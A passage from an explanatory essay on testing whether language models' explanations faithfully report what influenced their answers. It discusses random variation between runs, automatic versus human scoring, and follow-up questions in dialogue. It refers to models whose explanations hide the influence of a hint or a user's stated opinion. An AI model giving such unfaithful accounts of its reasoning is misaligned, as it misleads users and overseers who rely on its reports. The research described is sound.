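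Chance is another source of error. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, and argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this. If a model chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time with or without the hint, two runs will disagree 48% of the time. A program that compares one run with the hint to one without it would attribute all these disagreements to the hint and train the model to report an influence that does not exist. Running each version several times would reduce the problem.

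Even a fair and accurate score may not measure what people learn. All of these training experiments scored explanations automatically, whereas Hong and Roth tested explanations on people as well as on language models. Explanations that help a simulator may be too long, too technical or too brief for a loan applicant.

The experiments also scored explanations one at a time. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers should study counterfactual simulatability in dialogue, because people ask follow-up questions to work out what a system knows. Those questions could also supply some of the tests. If the woman with the donut asked, "Would you have said that if I hadn't told you what I think?", a program could rerun her original question without her opinion, compare the new answer with the model's reply to her follow-up, and use any mismatch for training. This would test the influences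 that users care about, including some that developers had not thought of.
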